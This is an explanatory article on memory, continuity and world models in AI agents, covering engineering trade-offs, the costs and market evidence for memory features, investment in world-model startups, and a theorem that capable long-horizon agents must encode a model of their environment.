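# Continuity, memory and world models in AI systems: why they sell, how they are built and what they mean for safety

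## What continuity, memory and world models are

Continuity, memory and world models are features that an AI system may need when its work runs over more than one exchange. Continuity is the ability to carry on a task or a relationship across interruptions without starting again. Memory is information that a system keeps from earlier experience and uses minutes or months later. A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. It might predict where a cup will end up if a robot's arm moves left, or how long a repair will take if the builder starts on Monday. The three subjects tend to come up together because an assistant that works on something for weeks has to track the state of the task and predict the effects of its next step. They are still separate pieces of engineering, and a product can have one without the others.

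### Why a language model starts from nothing

Most current AI assistants are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, numbers that are set during training and, in nearly every product, stay fixed after release. The output of a released model therefore depends only on the input text, apart from some deliberate randomness in choosing each token. That text has to fit into the context window, the limited number of tokens the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists one million tokens as the largest size available. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

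A chatbot can take account of what the user wrote five minutes ago because the application sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface between developers' programs and Claude as stateless by default, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its text requests the same way. A developer's program can even insert earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them. Both companies now offer to keep the transcript on their servers, which saves developers some work. The model still has to process the earlier text, though, and OpenAI charges for every earlier input token in a chain of responses each time the chain grows.

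A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, from start to reset. After the reset, the context window is empty. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If an assistant greets a returning user by name, software has put the name back into the window.

### One insurance claim over three months

Suppose a pipe bursts on 3 March and floods a kitchen. The householder reports it through her insurer's AI assistant and talks to the assistant eight more times before the insurer pays in early June. Meanwhile, a surveyor visits, and a builder sends an estimate and then a second one that replaces it.

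The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees their results. An observation is anything that reaches it, such as a message from the claimant, the surveyor's report or an error from the payment system. An action is anything it does, such as asking for a photograph or releasing money. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it has seen, not the insurance contract. Its state is the information it carries forward that affects what it does next, such as the fact that the second estimate has replaced the first.

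Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes these ideas in the notation that most of the field uses. The history up to step t is the sequence of observations o and actions a so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy π gives each possible action a probability, depending on that history and on the task g:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

The environment has its own rules. Its true situation s changes in a way that depends on the agent's action, and the agent sees only what the situation happens to reveal:

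sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ) and oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

In the flooded kitchen, s includes the damp behind a wall that nobody has photographed. Researchers also call s a "state", but it describes the kitchen itself, whereas the assistant's state is whatever the system has on record about the kitchen. Because the agent never sees s directly, a learned world model often predicts the next observation from the history and a candidate action, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). This differs from a policy, which takes the history and returns an action.

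The full history soon becomes too long to use, so a practical agent acts on something shorter. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes that arrangement with two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the new input, M is the memory, R reads the relevant part of the memory, and U updates it afterwards, using any feedback o and any reward signal r. On 20 April the claimant asks whether her estimate has gone through. R fetches a note that the second estimate is waiting for approval, the assistant tells her so, and U records that it has told her. Du stresses that U has to merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete entries, as well as add new ones. The two equations form a loop because what the agent does affects what U writes, which in turn affects what the agent does later. If U records the claimant's excess as £250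 when it is £500, the mistake can carry into every later calculation.

### Telling the three apart

Continuity is what the claimant experiences, and memory is the stored information behind it. A system can have memory without giving her continuity. In May she asks, "What about the other quote?" The insurer's store holds all her conversations and both estimates, but the search brings up the wrong document, and the assistant asks her to explain the whole matter again. This failure is likely because, as Du points out, a user's own words often make a poor search query. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, argue more generally that neither a long context window nor a search tool amounts to reliable long-term memory. A person or program still has to decide what to store, when to update it and what to delete.

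Conversely, if a human claims handler pastes a summary of the file into each new session, the claimant notices no break, although the AI system has kept nothing between sessions. The information is stored in the insurer's ordinary records.

A world model needs neither continuity nor memory. The insurer might run a tool that takes the current file and estimates that the repair will take three weeks if the insurer pays for drying equipment now, but that mould will add another month if it waits for the surveyor. The tool retains nothing afterwards. Conversely, an assistant could have every date and document at hand and still authorise the builder to tear out the wall before the surveyor has photographed it, because no part of the system predicts that this will destroy the evidence.

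The last distinction is less sharp in language models than in the example. Their training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, and Zhu suggests that learning to predict such text may produce an implicit world model. The same language model can then propose an action or forecast its result, depending on the prompt. So an assistant described as having no world model may still have an implicit one, but it usually lacks a separate model whose forecasts people can test.

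Researchers also disagree about how much the term should cover. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing power. Zhu's much wider definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) separates predictive world models, which forecast what follows from an action, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or video but may give an agent no information it can act on. This last distinction is probably the most useful for judging a product. For example, a convincing video of a flooded kitchen is little help to an insurer unless it changes correctly when the proposed repair changes.

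### Abstraction

Keeping and processing everything would cost too much. Suppose the claimant and the assistant exchange messages 100 times in one long session, and each exchange adds 500 tokens. The final request then carries 50,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. But each request repeats all the earlier exchanges, so over the session the model processes about 2.5 million tokens, roughly fifty times the length of the conversation. Developers can cache repeated text to make it cheaper, but it still takes up room in the window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

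The remedy is abstraction, a reduced description that treats situations as the same when their differences are judged not to matter. A ten-line summary of the claim is an abstraction of the transcript. A general rule that replaces many separate records is also an abstraction. In Du's example, a customer-support agent that has processed hundreds of returns condenses them into the rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for an express replacement. A world model for the insurer can likewise forecast cost and delay while ignoring the wording of the builder's emails.

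Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) took the same approach to a driving game in *World Models*, an earlier paper that shares the survey's title. Their system reduced each video frame to 32 numbers and made its predictions from those. They quote the engineer Jay Forrester, who wrote that a person picturing the world in their head "has only selected concepts, and relationships between them".

Which details to select depends on the decision they are for. The colour of the kitchen tiles doesn't affect whether the insurer is liable, but it matters to the estimate for replacing half of them. A summary written for the liability decision in March may therefore leave out details the assistant needs in May. There are formal conditions under which treating different situations as the same is harmless.

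### Where memory can sit

An AI system can hold information from the past in four places.

| Place | What it holds | In the insurance claim | How long it lasts | Reading and correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the present session and anything that software has put back | Today's chat and a note on the claim so far | Until a reset, or until the application cuts or summarises it | Easy, since it is text |
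| External store | Files, databases and searchable notes outside the model | Past chats, the survey, both estimates | As long as the operator keeps it | Usually easy, with logs and deletion |
| Hidden state | Numbers that the model computes as it reads | A numerical trace of the survey report | Usually one session | Hard, since no single number stands for a fact |
| Weights | Numbers that training sets | General knowledge of how burst-pipe claims go | Until someone retrains or edits the model | Hard, since a change can have side effects |

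Three of these rows match the division in *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and in AI agents. The row for hidden states draws on *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes two main forms. Transformers, the design behind most language models, keep a cache with an entry for every token they have read. The cache is precise, but it grows with the text. Recurrent models instead keep a state of fixed size and revise it with each token. This compressed summary can reflect a very long text, but new information may interfere with old.

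Authors use some terms differently. *AI Meets Brain* uses "parametric memory" to mean knowledge in the weights, while Han and colleagues also use it for the caches and other internal states.

An external store affects a language model only when software copies something from it into the model's input. In the simplest version, which Anthropic describes, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the application inserts the note before the user's first message in a new conversation, with no change to the model's weights.

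Weights are fixed in today's ordinary products, but they don't have to be. Zhoubian and colleagues cover designs such as Titans, which change some of their own weights while in use, and list drift and instability among the main risks of doing so. An external store also has practical advantages when the information is about people. Han and colleagues find that it offers the strongest support for tracing where a memory came from, controlling who may see it and proving its deletion, while memory inside the model offers the weakest. If the claimant asks the insurer to erase a medical detail that she mentioned in passing, staff can delete a record and any copies of it, but they have no comparably simple way to remove the detail from a set of weights.

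### A short history

The idea of an internal model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by running a small-scale model of reality, which takes fewer resources than trying things out for real. Shipbuilders, for example, designed the *Queen Mary* with the help of a model in a tank because testing plans on full-sized liners would be absurd. In control theory, Conant and Ashby proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must model the system it regulates, though the model may leave out detail. Early AI planners relied on models that people wrote by hand (*Business World Model*, 2026). Around 1990, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber each proposed agents that learn the model from experience. The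 term "world model" spread after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper. Their driving agent averaged 632 points when it saw only the current compressed frame and 906 when it also had the predictive model's hidden state, in a game that counts as solved at 900.

Memory for language models developed separately, and Du traces it to neural networks with external storage in 2014 and 2015. Retrieval-augmented generation followed in 2020 and let a model use documents found by a search. In 2023 the Generative Agents experiment gave 25 simulated townspeople a stored record of their experiences, which they used to plan their days. OpenAI brought memory to ordinary chatbot users in 2024 by adding it to ChatGPT. A long chat in 2024 or 2025 could still reach the limit of the context window, and the user then had to start again. Applications now commonly avoid this by compaction, in which the model summarises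 the conversation so far and the summary replaces the full text.

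## Deciding whether an application needs memory or a world model

Memory and prediction cost money to build and give a system new ways to fail, and many applications work well without them. A builder can usually tell what an application needs by asking one question about the past and one about the future.

An application needs memory if two different histories can lead to the same present input but call for different actions. A rule that looks only at the present input will respond the same way in both cases and get one of them wrong. Suppose the claimant with the flooded kitchen writes "Yes, go ahead" on 20 April. The assistant should approve the second estimate if its last message offered to do that, but close the claim if it offered that instead. It can't tell which to do without some record of its offer.

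The same comparison shows how much the assistant needs to remember, and for how long. A one-line note of the open offer is enough to tell these two histories apart. Histories that differ only in the last few minutes usually fit in the context window, while a difference that goes back to March needs persistent memory. Sometimes the builder can avoid the need for memory by changing the input. If the insurer's claims database attaches the open offer to every incoming message, the two histories produce different inputs and the assistant can stay stateless.

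A system needs to predict the result of an action before taking it when trial and error would be expensive, slow or irreversible. Otherwise, it can act, look at the result and correct its mistakes. The prediction can come from a learned world model, but a hand-written simulator or an engineer who has seen the same fault before may be enough. There is a proof that an agent capable of achieving enough long-term goals must contain a world model, but an implicit model doesn't replace a forecast that people can check.

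### Five applications

A translation tool can be almost stateless. The French sentence "L'avocat est prêt" can mean that the lawyer is ready or that the avocado is, depending on whether the sentences before it came from a court report or a recipe. The tool therefore needs memory only if it receives the text one sentence at a time instead of a whole page at once. A law firm also needs terms to be translated the same way from one month's contract to the next, but a glossary attached to each request is enough for that. Predicting outcomes with a world model adds little, since a user who dislikes a translation can discard it.

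A personal assistant needs persistent memory. If a user mentioned a nut allergy in January, the assistant needs to remember it when choosing a restaurant for Friday's dinner. The assistant can reverse most of its actions. Before the few it can't, such as paying a non-refundable deposit, it can ask the user, which is much simpler than building a world model.

A coding agent needs memory when its next step should depend on something it tried earlier that the code no longer shows. Suppose a test fails and the obvious fix is to upgrade a library, but the agent tried that yesterday, found that it broke the payment system, and undid the change. With a note in the project folder, the agent would know to try something else. It rarely needs to predict whether its code will work, because it can run the code on a copy and find out in minutes. Before changing a live customer database, however, it needs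 a rehearsal or a person's approval.

A household robot needs both memory and a world model. A closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the robot put the cup inside it a minute ago, so the robot has to remember what it did. It also has to predict the results of its actions, because a bad grip can break the cup, and even harmless attempts take time and wear out the robot.

A self-driving car needs prediction most of all, but the memory it needs can be very short. If a child walks behind a parked van, the cameras may show only the van two seconds later. The car should still slow down because it detected the child earlier. It has to predict that the child might step into the road, because it can't safely drive on to find out.

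### What an agent saves by remembering

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the alignment researcher Seth Herd makes the commercial case for memory by comparing an AI agent to an employee who knows a great deal but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office tasks from written instructions, but almost every job has details that the instructions miss. Even in data entry, an ordinary employee soon learns which errors are common, and a supervisor can mention once that two fields tend to get reversed. With the memoryless employee, the supervisor has to keep adding to the instructions. Builders of agents have been doing much the same by extending prompts or preparing extra training examples by hand, and Herd writes that they reportedly find it as maddening as the supervisor would.

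Herd also points out that memory can save computation. A model may reason at length to solve a problem, and an agent that keeps the solution doesn't have to repeat that reasoning or risk failing to find the solution next time. His wider argument is about safety, since what an agent learns may also change its alignment.

In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Companies now sell memory for this purpose. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store of files that agents can read and update across sessions. It includes customer results, such as a 97% cut in first-pass errors at Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer. An unsigned customer quotation gives the same 97% figure, along with a 27% fall in cost and a 34% fall in latency. Wisedocs reports that its document verification became 30% faster with the agents. At Netflix, agents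 carry forward corrections that people make mid-conversation, so staff don't have to update the prompts by hand.

These figures come from customers and appear in an announcement by Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting error rate or what the agents did before. A 97% reduction could mean going from 300 errors in 1,000 tasks to 9, or from 3 errors to almost none. The cost figure is probably the better guide for a buyer. If Rakuten's agents avoided nearly all their first-pass errors and the bill still fell by only about a quarter, most of the money was presumably going on work they had to do anyway. The results are believable for document checks and other repetitive jobs, where the same problems keep coming back, but they are weak evidence about jobs in which each task is new.

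### A break-even calculation

A buyer can do better by estimating how much memory would save on the task at hand. In an invented example, an agent needs $4 of computing and staff time to work out how one supplier formats its invoices, and the task comes up 20 times. Without memory, the agent has to work out the format every time, for a total of $80.

With memory, working out the lesson costs $4 the first time. On each of the other 19 occasions, the application spends $0.05 looking for the stored lesson and finds it 80% of the time. Otherwise, it has to work out the lesson again. The expected cost of each repeat is $0.05 + 0.2 × $4 = $0.85, so the total is $4 + 19 × $0.85, or about $20.

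So far we have assumed that the stored lesson is always right. Suppose instead that on each repeat there is a 5% chance that the agent acts on a stale memory, perhaps because the supplier has changed its format. If the mistake costs $10 to fix, it adds an expected $0.50 to the cost of each repeat. If it costs $100, it adds $5, which is more than working out the lesson again would cost.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of each repeat | Total for 20 tasks |
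|---|---|---|
| No memory | $4.00 | $80 |
| Memory that is never stale | $0.85 | About $20 |
| 5% chance of a $10 mistake | $1.35 | About $30 |
| 5% chance of a $100 mistake | $5.85 | About $115 |

In general, let C be the cost of working out the lesson, p the chance of recalling it, r the cost of looking, q the chance of acting on a stale memory and L the loss when that happens. Each repeat is cheaper with memory if

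pC > r + qL

With these figures, memory loses money on every repeat once a stale lesson costs more than $63, so extra repeats don't help. Below $63, each repeat saves money and helps recover the fixed costs. If the store costs $1,000 to build and a stale lesson costs $10, each repeat saves $2.65, so the agent needs 378 repeats to cover the cost of building it.

Checking whether the lesson still holds can change the result. Suppose the agent spends another $0.50 per repeat on this check, and it catches nine out of ten stale memories. Even with a $100 mistake, the total cost falls from about $115 to about $43, including the cost of working out the right lesson whenever the check finds a stale one. So it is worth finding out how quickly stored facts go out of date before spending money on better recall.

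### Where a stateless system is better

Some applications should respond to the same input with the same action, whatever came before it. An insurer deciding whether its policy covers a burst pipe shouldn't be influenced by the claimant's bad temper in an earlier chat. The same goes for marking exams or screening benefit applications. If earlier material shouldn't affect the decision, a system that can't see it is safer than one told to ignore it.

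A stateless system is also easier to audit. To rerun a decision, an investigator needs only the input, the model version and its settings, though randomness may change the output. If the system has memory, the investigator also needs the memory store as it was at the time, and has to find out which session wrote the relevant note. Good records make this possible, but the operator has to keep them and people have to read them. Anthropic's memory store for agents, for example, logs every change with the agent and session that made it, and developers can return to an earlier version.

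A product can offer conversations both with and without memory. ChatGPT has a Temporary Chat that neither uses nor updates memory. Claude's users can pause memory, and Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* explains that conversations during the pause stay out of the store even after the user turns memory back on. For an assistant that drafts letters and sometimes answers a private medical question, offering both seems better than keeping memory on or off for everything.

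### Whether memory keeps customers

Another reason to offer memory in a consumer product is that people may like the product more and stay with it. Commenting on Herd's post in 2025, the writer Gwern concluded that ChatGPT's new personalisation mostly retrieved pieces of old chats and added a written summary of the user. Gwern thought it presumably helped in the background, but "it has not made a big impact". Another commenter, Raphael Roche, found that ChatGPT seemed more intelligent as its memory filled up.

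Later experiments are closer to Gwern's view. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to three versions of a chatbot that discussed relationships with them for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version kept nothing between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile from a questionnaire. Over five days, how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Memory and profiles did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. *Tailored to you* also describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which access to past chats didn't change how engaging or likeable people found an AI but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

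*MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that remembered measurements from users' wearable devices. About 41% of the people who used this version praised its memory or use of data, compared with 14% in the comparison group, but the two groups rated the recommendations about the same. Both groups also wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, and the wearable data didn't substitute for that.

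None of this evidence shows whether customers stay for months, and five days is a short time for a memory to become useful. The longer studies provide weaker evidence. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion for 14 days. Their average rating of its immediate helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while their usage stayed about the same. The study links continued engagement to growing familiarity with the companion, and credits memory with making it feel more personal. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) reports a small pilot in which users felt that the assistant remembered them, but many others dropped out early. Investors still see room for improvement. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports on First Person Labs, a company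 founded on the idea that assistants can become much more personal than ChatGPT or Claude.

Memory may also keep customers from leaving for a rival they would otherwise prefer. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an assistant lose years of context and must teach a new one their preferences, so accumulated memory should favour the leading companies unless users can take it with them. The argument is reasonable, but the survey evidence doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. The rest may have stayed with one because of its memory, because it was better, or out of habit.

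Competitors clearly believe that losing context discourages people from switching assistants. Anthropic tells users on its sales page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work." Users paste a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant, which lists everything it has stored about them, and then paste that list into Claude. *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Google launched a similar tool in March 2026, weeks after Anthropic. Google's version can also import a whole chat history as a ZIP file, and Google promoted it again in November in *ICYMI* (2026).

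Transferring memories between assistants has limits. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* (2026) says that ChatGPT's official data export contains the conversations but no clean file of the memories, so the user has to ask for them in a chat. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. As of April 2026, Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* listed imports as unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

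Whether competition will keep memories portable is an open question. *Beyond Provenance* (2026), an economic model of personal AI memory, finds that a monopolist would not offer portability voluntarily. The paper leaves unresolved what would happen with several competitors, because every established company benefits from making it hard to leave. The paste-in tools avoid this problem for now, since they only require the old assistant to list what it has stored. Memory kept in ordinary files with a supported export gives buyers a firmer guarantee.

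### Memory and advertising

A company can also earn money from memory by using it to select ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. By August it had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system may draw on memories and recent chats to select an ad if the user has both memory and ad personalisation on. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but can't access the memories. OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

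Sources differ on whether ChatGPT personalises ads by default. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported in late August that memory did not yet affect which ads users saw, and that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it did. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* says users have to switch personalisation off. The difference may be regional, since OpenAI initially withheld personalised ads from the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

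Meta is taking a similar approach to OpenAI's. It disclosed on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's chats with its AI to target content and ads, according to a letter of complaint from the privacy group EPIC (2025).

It is unclear how much the memories add to advertising revenue. Digiday puts OpenAI's revenue target for ads at $2.5 billion, but Samantha Jacobson, who runs the company's advertising partnerships, told an industry audience that knowing who a person is "matters less" than knowing what they are trying to do at the moment. She has a commercial reason to say so, because OpenAI has promised not to give advertisers personal data. If she is right, though, most of the value is in the current conversation, which the system has without persistent memory. Users also value privacy, and in Zou's choice experiment they were willing to pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of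 their conversations.

### Who pays for world models

Demand for world models comes mainly from businesses that find real-world trials expensive. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes how Wayve, which develops self-driving software, uses one to generate rare events such as emergency braking and sudden cut-ins. Waymo also has its own driving simulator. Media companies are early customers too. Inc. Russia reports that Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services run projects on Reactor, a cloud service for world models. Reactor hopes to sell to robot makers next, because conventional simulators require developers to build objects and arrange scenes by hand.

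Other markets are further off. AMI Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, says it wants manufacturers, car makers and aerospace firms as customers, and it has partnered with the clinical AI company Nabla. Tran describes the healthcare plans as a long-term aspiration.

Investors have committed large sums anyway. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs each raised about $1 billion. Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Verdict, *AI world model startup Odyssey lands $310m in Series B*). In September, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported that Emulate, a new company, was seeking up to $700 million. The largest deal came later that month, when the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs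 for $8.2 billion in shares (CNA, *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*).

Revenue figures are much harder to find, and these investments are weak evidence of sales. World Labs does have a commercial product, Marble, which turns text, images or video into 3D scenes that customers can download. But Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD's chief scientist* quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called AMD's purchase of the company "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". Some of the investors also sell the computing power that world models need, so they could profit from it even if the models earn little. AMD and Nvidia both backed World Labs before the takeover, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. Amazon invested in Odyssey, which made Amazon's cloud business its preferred supplier.

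Running costs help explain which customers come first. Odyssey's chief executive has said that its Odyssey 2 model needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip for each user, and Goldman puts the price of a chip at up to $40,000. At that top price, a chip that runs continuously for four years costs about $1.14 an hour, before electricity and staff. A $10 monthly game subscription would therefore cover only about nine hours of play. For a robot maker, a few dollars of simulation may be well worth paying if it prevents one broken robot arm, provided the simulation accurately predicts when the real arm would break.

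## Why an agent with long-term goals must learn how its world works

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs an internal model of its world. Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. On this view, a robot should sense its surroundings often and react, instead of consulting a description that may be wrong. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that worked this way. One of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away from an obstacle. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry off. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects using a control program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

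Brooks later allowed "partial models of the world" in a reply to critics, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with one of his papers. But his work encouraged a model-free approach, in which an agent learns which actions succeed without learning a separate predictor of their effects.

Craik's argument and Conant and Ashby's theorem supported the opposing view, that flexible action requires an internal model. But the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each situation in one fixed way, and that it counts this rule as a model. A regulator that did the same thing in every situation could qualify. Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove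 a stronger result, that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent behaves can work out how its environment behaves.

### The theorem

The theorem applies to simple worlds with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities.

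A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair has eight steps, each with a required result, the goal has depth 8.

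The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, and that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability, with an error of at most

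|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper cuts the error by a factor of ten. The right-hand column describes an agent that may do only a tenth as well as the best one. At depth 11 the bound is uninformative for this agent, because simply guessing a probability of 0.5 would always give a smaller error. At depth 1,001, even this agent must encode the probability to within 0.07.

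The bound is much less informative about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.015 for a transition that happens 1% of the time, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot's grip on a wet cup holds 70% of the time. An investigator doesn't know this figure and can't inspect the robot's software, but can give the robot goals and see what it does first.

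The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. If it starts by closing its gripper, it must then try to grip the cup 50 times and succeed at most k times. If it starts by waving, it must try 50 times and succeed more than k times. It returns to the same position between attempts. The goal has depth 101 because the opening action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, the first to return and grip the cup and the second to get a particular result.

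The robot can't influence how often the grip holds, so it can only choose the likelier option. When k is 10, it should bet on more than 10 successes. The investigator raises k one step at a time until the robot's choice changes. At k = 34, the chance of more than 34 successes is 57%, and the chance of at most 34 is 43%. At k = 35, the chances are 45% and 55%, so the best agent switches its bet. Dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.7, the probability the investigator wanted.

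An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but that point will be close to the right one. With δ = 0.1, the robot must still switch at 35, because the 43% option at k = 34 would give it less than nine-tenths of the best available chance. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 34 to 36, giving an estimate between 0.68 and 0.72. The general bound is looser (0.07 for this grip at δ = 0.1) because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, a conservative limit on how far a random count strays from its average, so that one formula covers every case.

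The robot never has to make the 50 attempts, since its first action reveals its choice. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. Richens and colleagues say their method completes a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives the world model from a policy and a goal.

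The result does not hold at all for short-sighted agents, which care only about the outcome of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. Suppose a drawer opens more often when a robot pulls the left handle than the right. The robot will pull the left one whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%, so its choice doesn't show which pair is correct. The paper proves that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It concludes that world models become necessary only when goals have several parts and extend over several steps.

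### Testing the method

The experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities.

For the agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. The error probably levelled off because the agents' own estimates were no more accurate than that. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly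 all of what the agents had learned.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. This suggests that the method is more robust than the theorem alone implies. But the agents were all model-based, meaning that each one learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but it doesn't test the claim about model-free agents.

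### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

A randomised agent must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options every time, which guarantees at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing. Its error bound is also worse, at about 0.12 for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also simplified the test goals. The original goals allow successes and failures in any order, so they combine an enormous number of sequences. His version offers just two sequences, such as one success or ten failures in a row, and for agents that don't randomise the error shrinks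 faster as the goals get deeper.

The extension to hidden states is less useful than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can complete the attempts by moving at random for as long as it takes. Nothing penalises delay, and the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. It only has to know the odds when it makes its first choice. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities.

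Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied a more practical kind of uncertainty, in which the agent can see its present state but isn't told which of several environments it is in. For example, a cleaning robot might work in two flats with identical taps, but with hot water on the left in one and on the right in the other. The paper proves that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both flats, its memory must differ between them by the time it reaches the tap. This is a formal version of the two-histories test for whether an application needs memory.

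The memory could still be very small, since the single note "hot is left" would be enough. Yamin and colleagues show that the local transition probabilities can be worked out from memory only when the memory also holds enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals.

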